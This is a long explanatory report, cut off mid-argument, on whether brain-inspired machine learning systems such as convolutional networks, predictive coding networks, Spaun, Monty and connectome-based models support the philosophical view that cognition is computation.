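# Brain-Inspired Machine Learning as Evidence on Whether Cognition Is Computation

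## What computationalism claims and what brain-inspired machine learning is

Computationalism is the view that cognition, which includes perception, memory, reasoning, planning and language use, is at least in part computation performed by the nervous system. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes held that to reason is to add and subtract. It took its modern form when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts applied Alan Turing's mathematics of computation to networks of nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943).

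Brain-inspired machine learning descends from the same work as computationalism. Engineers build learning systems whose architecture, learning rule or hardware they deliberately copy from findings about the brain. Several of these systems now perform tasks that people perform by perceiving and thinking, and philosophers and neuroscientists cite that success as evidence for computationalism. They argue that since a machine built roughly like the brain does these tasks by computing, the brain probably does too. Whether this inference is sound depends on what computationalists claim and on what it means for a given machine to be built like the brain.

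### The generic thesis and specific hypotheses

In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini (2023) treat computationalism as a family of research programmes that differ a good deal in ambition. On the most ambitious version, computation alone accounts for every cognitive phenomenon. Piccinini remarks in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that few people, if any, believe this. He defends the weaker claim that computation is a necessary and important part of the explanation of most cognitive processes. This claim could be true even if a full account of thinking might also have to explain consciousness, how mental states come to be about things, or what the body contributes. It would lose its interest only if computation turned out to play a minor part in a few processes.

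The generic thesis is that the brain computes. Specific hypotheses are about what a given circuit computes and how. Colombo and Piccinini list some that neuroscientists have put forward: the olfactory system computes probability distributions over possible odours, dopamine neurons encode errors in the prediction of reward, and cells in the retina act as linear filters. Any of these could be false and the brain could still compute something else by other means. But if the olfactory system does compute a probability distribution, the generic thesis is true.

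The word "really" distinguishes this claim from an anti-realist reading that Colombo and Piccinini also describe. On that reading, talk of neural computation is an analogy that helps scientists predict and simplify, without committing them to any view of what the brain literally does. Similarly, a system can have a computational model without itself computing. Such a model is a program that represents the system's states and calculates how they change. Meteorologists, for example, use these programs to model storms without concluding that storms compute.

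### What counts as computation

If the notion of computation is too loose, the generic thesis becomes trivial. One could describe the tides as following an algorithm that takes the position of the Moon and returns the height of the sea. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if a system computes whenever one can map its physical states onto the states of some abstract computation, then a rock computes almost anything, because such mappings are easy to construct. Philosophers have answered by adding conditions. On the mechanistic account, which Piccinini and others favour, a physical system computes only if computing is one of its functions, and it has that function because the computing contributes to an organism's goals or contributed to the survival of earlier organisms. Fingernails fail this test, but critics doubt that it can include brains and still exclude stomachs.

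*Computation vs. Information Processing*, by Piccinini and Scarantino, gives the broadest useful definition of computation. A process is a generic computation if its function is to manipulate states or signals, called "vehicles", according to a rule, and if all that matters about the vehicles is how they differ along some relevant dimension. Digital, analog and neural computation are all kinds of generic computation.

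Digital computation works on strings of digits. A digit here is any state that the system can reliably distinguish from states of other types, and it need not stand for a number. The standard example is Turing's abstract machine of 1936, in which a head moves along a tape of cells and reads one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines when the machine writes, moves, changes state or halts. Colombo and Piccinini describe a simple Turing machine that replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with 0 as it moves along the tape, and halts when it reads a blank, so it turns 011 into 100.

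Analog computers work on continuous variables, such as a voltage that can take any value within a range, and engineers built them to solve certain differential equations. Their results always have a margin of error, because no device can distinguish values that are arbitrarily close together. People also call a process "analog" if it varies continuously. Piccinini points out that the weather and digestion are analog in this loose sense, but that does not make them computers.

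Neurons signal mainly with spikes, brief all-or-none electrical pulses that follow one another in trains. McCulloch and Pitts took this all-or-none character as a sign that the brain is digital. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue instead that spike trains are neither strings of digits nor continuous variables, because they consist of discrete events but are graded like continuous signals. They conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics. Piccinini and Scarantino left that question open, and readers can follow most of this report without settling it.

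### The classical and the neural version

Classical computationalism holds that thought is the rule-governed manipulation of language-like digital symbols. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, a thinker has mental words such as JOHN, LOVES and MARY, which combine into JOHN LOVES MARY or MARY LOVES JOHN, and mechanical rules operate on these mental sentences much as a Turing machine's rules operate on marks. Defenders of the view mean this literally. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against the phrase "the computer metaphor" partly for that reason and partly because "computer" suggests a programmable device. The classical view does not require the mind to be programmable, and most Turing machines are not programmable either. Not every digital process is classical, since the machine that swaps 0s and 1s contains nothing resembling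 a sentence.

Neural computationalism holds that the brain computes through networks of neurons, in its own, largely non-digital way. What a network does depends on which neurons connect to which and how strongly. Its rules map incoming activity and present state to outgoing activity, and the brain can conform to such a rule without storing a statement of it. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) gives the example of rectified linear summation, which adds up the inputs and passes on the total only if it is positive. Neural computationalism does not exclude sentence-like representations. Whether the brain has them, and in what format, is the subject of the long dispute over a "language of thought". "Connectionism", the explanation of cognition by neural networks, is compatible with computationalism, though writers sometimes treat the two as rivals. Everybody grants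 that neural networks carry out cognition, but there is disagreement over whether what they carry out is computation.

### Medium flexibility, and why functionalism is a separate doctrine

A machine that swaps 0s and 1s could use ink on paper, voltages in a chip or beads on a wire. Its function can be carried out in physically different media because only some abstract features of the medium matter. This property is called medium flexibility, or "medium independence" in older texts and many current ones.

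Every process with medium flexibility is multiply realizable, but a multiply realizable process may lack medium flexibility. For minds, multiple realizability is the possibility that the same mental state or capacity occurs in physically different systems. Colombo and Piccinini illustrate the difference with the circulation of the blood. This function is multiply realizable because either muscle or an artificial pump of steel and plastic can drive it. It lacks medium flexibility because the thing circulated has to be blood, and a device that circulated voltages instead would not keep anyone alive. A process with medium flexibility does not depend on a particular medium in this way.

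Applied to the brain, medium independence means that a spike train's function depends on its frequency or timing, which a different physical signal could share, and not on the particular ions that carry the current. Piccinini bases one of his main arguments for computationalism on this claim. The philosopher Corey Maley argues that medium independence can be understood in two ways and that neither correctly identifies computation, because one includes too many things and the other excludes neural computation, which it was supposed to cover. The Brains Blog's *The case against medium independence* (2024) objects that a process ignoring most features of its medium wastes some of the medium's capacity to carry information. It argues that because brains have limited energy, evolution should have favoured solutions that exploit the medium they have.

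Functionalism is the doctrine that mental states are defined by their causal roles. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn causes distress and avoidance. Functionalism is often paired with computationalism because Putnam introduced the two together in the 1960s, in a "machine functionalism" that treated mental states as states of a device resembling a Turing machine. But neither doctrine implies the other, and Fodor complained that philosophers conflate them. A causal role specifies what must cause what, but not how. A state could therefore fill its role through a process that depends on the specific chemistry of its medium, as the heart's pumping depends on blood. A mind with such states would satisfy functionalism without computing. Conversely, Fodor's own theory makes thinking computational without requiring that beliefs and desires be defined by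 their causal roles. So an argument that minds could exist in silicon does not by itself establish that the brain computes.

### The McCulloch-Pitts unit

The network of 1943 is the simplest case in which all these ideas meet. In modern notation a McCulloch-Pitts unit has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each either 1 (active) or 0 (silent). Each input has a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires, giving the output 1, if the sum reaches a threshold θ:

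output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

If both weights are 1, a unit with threshold θ = 2 fires only when both inputs are active, which is the logical operation AND. With θ = 1, it fires when at least one input is active, which is OR.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | AND (θ = 2) | OR (θ = 1) | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 needs 2: 0 | 1 | 1 |
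| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 needs 2: 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives exclusive-or, "one or the other but not both", which no single unit can produce. Suppose some choice of w₁, w₂ and θ did. The unit must not fire when both inputs are inactive, so θ > 0. It must fire when only x₁ is active, so w₁ ≥ θ, and when only x₂ is active, so w₂ ≥ θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ. The unit therefore fires when both inputs are active, which contradicts exclusive-or.

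Adding a second layer solves this problem. Unit A has weight 1 from x₁, weight −1 from x₂ and a threshold of 1, so it fires only when x₁ is on and x₂ is off. Unit B has the two weights swapped, so it fires only when x₂ is on and x₁ is off. Unit C takes A and B as inputs, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so it computes "A or B", which is exclusive-or. A and B recode the problem into a form that one threshold can handle, and deeper networks repeat this kind of recoding many times.

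McCulloch and Pitts counted synapses, the junctions between neurons, instead of using numerical weights. A cell in their model needs a fixed number of active synapses to fire. In their diagrams the number is two, so an input that must fire a cell by itself makes two connections to it. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the cell from firing, whereas the negative weight above only subtracts from the total. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks can do the same things with either kind of inhibition, apart from differences in timing.

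McCulloch and Pitts's other proofs mainly concern networks without "circles", meaning closed loops of activity. For any such network, one can write a formula of propositional logic, with time indices, that describes when each cell fires. Conversely, for any formula built from "and", "or", "and not" and a one-step delay, one can construct a network whose behaviour the formula describes. Plain "not" is excluded because a cell with a positive threshold cannot fire when nothing excites it. They illustrated the method with an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels cold if it touches the skin for longer. They designed a small network of heat and cold receptors that behaves this way. They offered it only as a possible mechanism and noted that other networks would produce the same illusion. They also observed that indefinitely many networks realise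 any given formula.

The idealisations were severe. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, a close study of the paper, goes through its five assumptions:

- a neuron either fires or does not;
- a fixed number of active synapses fires it, whatever its recent history;
- the only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse;
- any active inhibitory synapse prevents firing;
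- the structure of the network never changes.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons become temporarily harder to excite after firing, and that learning alters connections. They replied that for every network that changes, there is a fixed one that behaves the same way, but they did not consider this formal equivalence a factual explanation. Piccinini identifies the assumption about delay as the crucial one. It treats all the cells as working in step, as if to a common clock, so McCulloch and Pitts could use the logic of discrete states instead of the differential equations that the biophysicists around Pitts had been using. They also made the philosophical assumption that each pulse has the content of a proposition, and gave almost no argument for it.

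McCulloch and Pitts only conjectured the link between their networks and Turing machines. Near the end of their paper, they wrote that it is "easily shown" that a network with a tape, scanners and the means to move them can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and that without a tape it can compute less, but they gave no proof. Later writers have credited them with proving that neural networks can compute anything a digital computer can, a misconception that McCulloch helped to spread. The mathematician Stephen Kleene found their treatment of networks with loops obscure, and in the 1950s he independently worked out what such networks can compute. Without a tape, the networks are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite number of states and no external memory.

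The episode shows how the generic thesis can survive the rejection of a specific hypothesis. Hardly anyone now believes that single spikes are propositions or that the brain's neurons operate in synchronized time steps, but many who reject both ideas still agree with McCulloch and Pitts that brains compute and that their computations explain mental activity.

### Levels of analysis

Saying that a machine and a brain "do the same thing" is ambiguous unless we specify the level of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels in an influential 1982 book, and Piccinini explains them with multiplication. The computational level describes the function the system computes, in this case multiplication. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as summing partial products, as schoolchildren do when they work out 23 × 14 as 92 + 230. The implementation level describes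 the physical parts, such as a microchip.

Piccinini argues that this scheme omits a level between algorithm and hardware, the computational architecture, which is the organised set of computing components on which an algorithm runs. In an ordinary computer these are the central processor and the memory. An algorithm that sums partial products has to store them until it adds them, so a device without a suitable memory cannot run it, however good its chips. Marr had already included this level, under the name "mechanisms", in a 1976 paper with Tomaso Poggio. According to Poggio, Marr dropped it from the book to keep the framework simple, and because in the nervous system one has to study the single existing implementation to learn the architecture anyway.

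Restoring the architectural level makes facts about neurons and their connections evidence about the brain's architecture, which limits the algorithms the brain could be running. With only three levels, it is easy to assign all such facts to implementation and suppose that psychologists can discover the mind's algorithms without them. The four levels also help identify where any resemblance between artificial networks and the cortex could lie. Most of these networks are programs running on ordinary digital chips, so the resemblance must be in the architecture, the algorithm or the function computed, not in the hardware.

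### Artificial networks and how they relate to brains

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of units before it. Current networks replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a graded response, very often the rectified linear rule described above. Deep networks have many layers. A network's weights store what it has learned, and large networks have billions of weights.

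McCulloch and Pitts set their weights by hand, but these networks have too many for that, so the weights are set by training. The trainer supplies an input, compares the output with a target, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a unit with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 has an output of 1. If the target is 3, the output is 2 too low. If the error is measured as half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so a larger weight would lower the error. A step of one tenth of the slope raises the weight to 0.9 and the output to 1.8, and repeating the step brings the output closer to 3. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight, from the last layer back to the first. The method would not work with a hard threshold, because the output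 is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the slope is zero and does not show which way to change the weight.

*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes deep networks as highly abstracted but inspired by biological brains. Being inspired by the brain is one of three relations a system can have to it, and discussions of the evidence often fail to distinguish the three.

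A system is brain-inspired when its designers took an idea from neuroscience and then developed it to improve performance, without requiring it to remain faithful to the biology. Piccinini uses "connectionism" for work of this sort, which shows how a network could possibly produce a cognitive capacity but is not constrained by neuroscientific evidence. The McCulloch-Pitts network for the heat illusion is an early example.

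Designers who constrain a system by anatomy give it components and connections that anatomists have found, and avoid arrangements that conflict with those findings, even ones that would work better. This approach belongs to what Piccinini calls computational neuroscience, which appeals to biological structures and has to fit the evidence about them.

Fitting means adjusting numbers until a model predicts recorded brain activity. Sometimes the numbers are the network's own weights. More often, researchers leave the trained network unchanged and fit only an encoding model, which predicts the recorded activity from the network's internal activity. Even a network trained only on photographs can be used this way.

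None of the three relations guarantees another. A model whose wiring resembles nothing in the brain may fit a set of recordings closely if it has enough adjustable parameters, and a model that copies the brain's wiring in detail may predict the same recordings badly, because a wiring diagram does not include the strengths of the connections.

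## Learning systems modelled on the cortex

The learning systems cited in the debate over computationalism draw on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and speech, in very different ways. Some copy its arrangement of cells or the connections between its areas, while others implement a theory of the cortex that neuroscientists still dispute. All of them also contain parts that engineers invented because they worked, so a system's success is better evidence about the brain the more it depends on the parts that came from the brain.

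### Convolutional networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them bars and edges of light. Each cell responded only to stimuli in a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. The cells they named "simple" responded to a line of one orientation at one position. "Complex" cells also preferred one orientation but kept responding when the line shifted a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets this tolerance by pooling input from many simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions.

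Kunihiko Fukushima turned the suggestion into a working network, the neocognitron, in 1980. Each of its "S-cells" detects a pattern in a small patch of the image, and each "C-cell" responds if any nearby S-cell of one type is active. Fukushima stacked several pairs of these layers, so that later cells responded to larger and more complicated patterns, and cells in the last layer responded to a whole digit almost wherever it appeared. The first pair of layers had a basis in the recordings, but repeating the same two steps in the later layers was largely his extrapolation.

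The neocognitron learned without labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues kept its general design but trained their network by backpropagation on labelled handwritten digits. Today's convolutional networks descend from theirs. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) presents this line from Hubel and Wiesel to LeCun as a clear case of engineers turning a finding about the brain into an algorithm.

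For example, suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 5, 5, 5. A detector, which plays the part of the simple cells, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Moving the detector along the row gives 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks an edge. If the edge moves one place to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 5, 0. A second unit, which plays the part of a complex cell, passes on the largest of these outputs, so it gives 5 in both cases.

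Convolutional networks apply the same detector, with the same weights, at every position. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) explain in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that an object can occur anywhere in an image, so a network that has learned a feature in one place should not have to learn it again elsewhere. A detector that covers 3 × 3 pixels needs 9 weights if all positions share them, whereas separate detectors at 10,000 positions would need 90,000. But this sharing is an engineering device, since no known mechanism in the cortex copies the strength of one synapse to another several millimetres away. Separate patches of cortex could still arrive at similar detectors because similar edges occur all over the visual field.

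With enough layers and labelled photographs, convolutional networks can learn to sort images into thousands of categories. ResNet-50, a widely used one, has more than 23 million weights. These networks also predict activity in the visual cortex fairly well, which is the main reason people cite them in arguments about the brain. Signals in a standard convolutional network travel only from input to output, whereas the visual cortex also has many connections running the other way.

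### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

To improve a network, a learning rule must determine how much each unit contributed to the final error. Doerig and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it, but it uses information that does not seem to be available at a synapse.

In a chain of two connections, an input of 2 passes through a weight of 0.5, so the middle unit has activity 1. That activity passes through a weight of 3, so the output is 3, while the target is 5. If the error is again half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the first weight is (3 − 5) × 3 × 2 = −12. The 2 is the activity arriving at the first connection, which a synapse could plausibly register. The −2 is an error at the far end of the chain, and the 3 is the strength of a different synapse.

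Signals normally travel one way along a nerve fibre, so to use backpropagation the brain would need a second set of connections to carry the error back, and their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989. Another objection is that the errors sent back in backpropagation's second pass leave the units' activity unchanged, while feedback in the cortex changes the activity of the cells it reaches. Spikes are also all-or-none, so they have the same flat slope as a hard threshold.

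Several proposals drop one or more of these requirements:

- In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, errors return through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually change until the random feedback pushes them in a useful direction. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and some related ones fell far behind backpropagation on a large image-recognition task.
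- In equilibrium propagation, by Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio (2017), the network settles twice, first freely and then with its output nudged towards the target. Each connection changes according to how the joint activity of its two ends differs between the two states. The method needs no separate channel for errors, but it does need two-way connections of equal strength and some memory of the first state.
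- Jordan Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Blake Richards (2017) used the shape of the cortex's pyramidal cells, which receive much of their feedback on branches far from the cell body. If a cell keeps that input apart from its ordinary input, it can carry a signal and a correction to the signal at the same time.

Nobody has shown that the cortex learns in any of these ways. The objection also concerns how a network gets its weights, so a network trained by an unbiological method might still end up resembling an adult visual system. Predictive coding, a fourth candidate, is also a theory of what the cortex does when it is not learning.

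### Predictive coding

Wherever a lower area of the neocortex sends a connection forward to a higher one, it gets a connection back. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that the backward connections carry predictions of the lower area's activity and that the forward connections carry only the errors in those predictions. The two-way wiring is known from anatomy, but their account of what it does is a hypothesis.

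The simplest version has one level and no nonlinearity. The input is x, the level's state r is its current estimate of what caused x, and the weights W turn r into a prediction Wr.

error: e = x − Wr

state update: r ← r + η Wᵀe

weight change: W ← W + α e rᵀ

Here η and α are small step sizes, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. For a single weight, Wᵀ equals W. Suppose the input is 10, the weight 2 and the state 4. The prediction is 8 and the error is 2. With η = 0.1, the state rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 to 4.4, the prediction becomes 8.8 and the error falls to 1.2. The next step reduces the error to 0.72, and the state approaches 5, where the prediction is exact.

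In a hierarchy, the level above also predicts the state, and the state moves towards that prediction too. If the level above predicts 4 and both errors count equally, the state settles at 4.8, which leaves an error of 0.4 in the prediction of the input. With α = 0.01, this error increases the weight by 0.01 × 0.4 × 4.8, or about 0.02, so the same state will predict the input slightly better next time. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the two updates as inference, which quickly revises the estimate of what is out there, and learning, which slowly revises the model of the world. Full versions also weight each error by its reliability, so that a noisy input moves the state less.

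The weight change appeals to neuroscientists because it multiplies the error at one end of a connection by the state at the other, and both are present at the connection. Rao and colleagues report that under specific assumptions these local changes converge to the ones backpropagation would make. The weight transport problem returns, because the state update sends errors forward through Wᵀ, the same weights that carry predictions back. It is milder here because the two sets of synapses would change by the same product of error and state, so they could come to match without either copying the other.

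Rao and Ballard's model, trained on patches of natural photographs, developed edge detectors. It also reproduced a puzzling property of many visual cells, which respond less to a long line than to a short one. Lines in natural scenes tend to continue, so the higher level predicts the long line well and little error remains. Rao and colleagues think the evidence for predictive coding in real brains is growing, and cite cells in the visual and auditory cortex that seem to encode predictions or errors. Zador and colleagues call the framework influential but the direct physiological evidence contested.

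For years, networks that followed the theory strictly performed much worse than ordinary deep networks. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) introduces Predictive Brain Networks, which narrow the gap. Each level has an encoder that compresses activity from below and a decoder that predicts the next input. No error passes between levels during learning. After training on video, the main version classified filmed actions much better than PredNet, the best-known earlier network of this kind, though the standard networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt still did best. It matched human brain scans at least as well as those two did.

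The network can also represent how uncertain its predictions are. Gütlin and colleagues gave it sequences in which a white square jumped between the corners of a black image with fixed probabilities. From the top left, for example, it went to the top right half the time and to the bottom left otherwise. They repeated each prediction many times with units switched off at random, and the predictions varied more when the next jump was harder to predict.

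This only partly supports Rao and Ballard's 1999 theory. Learning is local to each level but not to each synapse, because gradients still flow within levels. The main version also learns by distinguishing the true next input from inputs taken from other moments, and Gütlin and colleagues accept that a brain would need some kind of memory to do that. The network generally did worse when it subtracted its predictions from the input, as Rao and Ballard had proposed. Gütlin and colleagues think subtraction removes whatever is predictable, leaving higher levels too little to build on. In the versions that worked best, prediction errors drive the learning, but the signal sent upward is a compressed description of the input.

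Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, in their case the next fragment of text. Rao and colleagues treat this shared objective as almost the only similarity. Language models train by backpropagation, and they keep a long stretch of past text available instead of maintaining a state and correcting it when predictions are wrong.

### Spaun

The networks described so far model a single sense, usually vision. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), connects seeing to remembering, deciding and acting. It has about 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. It receives images of 28 × 28 pixels through a single fixed eye and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. Its parts correspond to areas of the cortex and structures beneath it, including the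 basal ganglia, which help select actions.

Spaun performs eight tasks, and a symbol at the start of the input indicates which one is wanted. Nobody changes the model between tasks. It can:

- copy the style of a handwritten digit;
- recognise a digit;
- learn by trial and error which of three options pays best;
- repeat a list from memory;
- count on from a given number;
- answer questions about a list, such as which digit came third;
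- work out a pattern from a few examples and apply it to a new case;
- complete puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests.

To remember the list 2, 4, 6, Spaun compresses the image of each digit into a pattern of activity that represents a vector, which is a long series of numbers. It then combines each digit's vector with a vector for its position and adds the three results. Reversing the combination for position two yields a noisy version of the vector for 4, and another network replaces that with the closest stored vector. Longer lists produce more noise and therefore more mistakes. Like people, Spaun remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It counts at about 0.4 seconds per number, which is within the range for people counting silently.

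Spaun's neurons, spikes and layout come from neuroscience, while its operations on vectors come from Eliasmith's theory of how the brain represents things. To make a group of neurons perform an operation, its designers wrote the operation as a mathematical function and solved for the connection weights that would approximate it. Only a few parts learned from experience, including the visual system and the connections that change with reward in the three-option task, and Spaun cannot learn a ninth task by itself. Spaun shows that spiking neurons in a roughly brain-like layout can carry out these computations. It is weaker evidence that the brain performs the same ones, because its designers specified most of them in advance.

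### The Thousand Brains theory and Monty

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the cortex looks much the same throughout. He proposed that it consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column, a narrow cylinder of cells running through all its layers. In the Thousand Brains theory, which Jeff Hawkins and colleagues developed from this idea, each column is a small learning system that senses, moves and builds models of whole objects. A column receives input from only a tiny patch of skin or retina at any moment, so it has to combine what it senses with information about where the patch is on the object. According to the theory, columns track this location using cells like grid cells, which help an animal track its position in a room.

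The Thousand Brains Theory relies on the anatomical finding that regions throughout the cortex, including sensory ones, send connections to motor centres. Rao and colleagues cite the same finding in favour of "active predictive coding", an extension of predictive coding in which every area also selects actions. The Thousand Brains Theory's claim that every cortical column contains grid-like cells is more speculative. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) extends the theory to long-range connections and describes the cortex as a "heterarchy", in which regions form a hierarchy but also work in parallel, each with its own inputs and outputs.

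Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software built on the theory. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator. A sensor moves over an object and, at each point, reports the location, the orientation of the surface and features such as colour. A "learning module", the counterpart of a column, stores each point in a three-dimensional coordinate system specific to the object. In these tests, the experimenters supplied the object's name and rotation during learning.

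Recognition uses the same stored points. The module keeps many hypotheses at once, each with an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score. When the sensor moves, the module shifts every hypothesised location by the same movement, corrected for the hypothesised rotation, and compares what the sensor detects with what the model has stored there. If the sensor moves sideways from a curved wall and meets a handle, the score for "mug" rises and the score for "soup can" falls. A mismatch in surface orientation lowers a score but a mismatch in colour cannot, so shape matters more than colour. Monty can also choose its next movement by finding the point where its two best hypotheses differ most. If those are "spoon" and "fork" and the sensor is on the handle, it moves to the end where a fork would have prongs.

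Several modules can "vote". For each of its hypotheses, a module calculates where another module's sensor should be, given the distance between the two sensors. Two modules therefore support each other only if their locations fit together on one object, not merely because both are touching something mug-like. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate.

| Test condition | Objects correctly identified |
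|---|---|
| Rotations seen in learning | 98.6% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| New rotations and sensor noise | 88.1% |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% |

After a single view of each of 77 objects, Monty identified about half of them from new angles, where chance would give 1.3%. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, identified about 30% when Leadholm and colleagues trained it from scratch on the same views. Another transformer, already trained on 14 million photographs, matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their rotation. Monty learned the objects one after another with little forgetting, while a transformer lost earlier objects as it learned new ones. Monty changes only the stored points for the current object, so learning a spoon doesn't change what it has stored about a mug.

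Monty's advantages on this task are real, but they may come largely from its built-in geometry. The programmers gave Monty three-dimensional coordinates and the rules for rotating them, whereas the transformers had to learn about rotation from examples. Monty also contains no simulated neurons. Its only resemblance to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together, is that it ties a feature to a location in one step. Leadholm and colleagues say they were not aiming for biological realism at that level.

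The Thousand Brains Project's *Capabilities of the System* lists recognising partly hidden objects and some learning without supervision among Monty's existing abilities. Monty's developers are still working on categories, objects made of parts, objects that bend or move, and using models to change things in the world. Language, abstract concepts and the modelling of other minds are later goals. The project's *2026/04* (2026), a video review of the first quarter, reports better modelling of objects made of parts and a working prototype that connects Monty to a physics simulator. Hawkins's claim that columns handle mathematics and social concepts the same way they handle mugs remains untested in software.

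### Models wired from measured connections

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Some connectomes record connections between individual neurons, and others only between brain areas. Researchers who build a model from a connectome start with the wiring and see what the resulting network does.

The most detailed brain wiring maps come from small animals. Zador and colleagues note that the map of the fruit fly's brain is now complete down to individual synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to simulate more than 125,000 neurons, basing connection strengths on the number of synapses between each pair. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, although the model had not been trained. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types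 in the fly's visual system and fitted the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training it to detect motion in video. After training, many of its units responded like the corresponding cells in the fly. However, flies have no cortex, and no comparable map exists for a whole mammalian brain.

Modellers of the mammalian cortex mostly use measurements of how strongly one area projects to another. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) reviews models built this way for humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. Each area in such a model stands for a named brain area, so researchers don't have to search for the layer of an artificial network that best matches, say, the primary visual cortex.

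One model of the macaque cortex simulates an experiment in which monkeys report whether they saw a very faint stimulus. As in the recordings from monkeys, activity in the model's primary visual cortex follows what was on the screen, and activity in its prefrontal cortex follows the report, even when the report is wrong. When a monkey reports a stimulus that was not there, prefrontal activity averaged across trials appears to climb gradually. In the model, this activity jumps suddenly at a different moment on each trial, and averaging the trials produces the smooth climb. The model therefore predicts sudden jumps in monkeys too, which experimenters could check in single trials.

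Most of these models do not learn their tasks. Wang describes separate work in which researchers train networks on cognitive tasks and include realistic cell types but not measured wiring. One such network learned to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, and its performance dropped to chance when the modellers silenced one type of inhibitory cell. Wang wants to combine the two approaches and calls the existing attempt a baby step. That attempt, a macaque model presented as a conference poster in 2023, learned to judge whether two shapes separated by a delay were the same, while its connections stayed close to the measured proportions.

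### What each family copies and omits

| Family | Copied from the brain | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Small receptive fields; detection followed by pooling; a hierarchy of layers | Spikes; feedback connections, in the standard version; a learning rule known to occur in the brain |
| Predictive coding | Two-way connections between levels; weight changes from local signals | Spikes and most cell types, in the usual versions; confirmed error signals throughout the cortex |
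| Spaun | Spiking neurons; the rough layout of the cortex and basal ganglia | Learning of most connections; the ability to acquire new tasks |
| Monty | Repeated columns; narrow sensory input; movement as part of perception | Neurons and spikes; the wiring inside a column |
| Connectome-based models | Measured connections between neurons or areas | Directly measured strengths of individual synapses; learning, in most versions |

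## The argument from successful models to a computing brain

Colombo and Piccinini say that philosophers who cite working models in support of computationalism usually rely on inference to the best explanation. They argue that a line of research has succeeded and that the best explanation of its success is that the brain computes, so the brain probably does. These philosophers rarely claim to have proved computationalism, since a better explanation could overturn the conclusion. Colombo and Piccinini give two such arguments relevant to brain-inspired systems, one from the success of computational modelling and one from the success of AI. Piccinini's 2025 essay on the language of thought adds two deductively valid arguments, which can be disputed only by disputing their premises.

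### Four arguments

The argument from modelling concerns research in psychology and neuroscience.

1. Computational models of mental capacities succeed. They fit many kinds of data, predict new results and answer questions about what would happen if conditions changed.
2. These models attribute computations to the mind or brain.
3. So the mind or brain probably performs those computations.

Scientists reason this way about many things they cannot see directly. The second premise is meant to exclude successful models of things that do not compute, and the main difficulty with the argument is whether it can.

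The argument from AI concerns what engineers have built.

1. If minds are computing systems, engineers should be able to reproduce mental computations, or equivalent ones, in machines.
2. Engineers have built computing machines with a growing range of capacities that require intelligence in people.
3. So it is more plausible that minds are computing systems.

Colombo and Piccinini's examples in 2023 included the chatbots LaMDA and ChatGPT. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which strengthens the second premise but not the step to the conclusion. That step would be a fallacy as a deduction, like inferring from a wet street that it has rained. As an inference to the best explanation, it can give the conclusion some support, but how much depends on how likely such capable AI systems would be if minds did not compute.

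Piccinini's argument from medium flexibility starts from what computation is.

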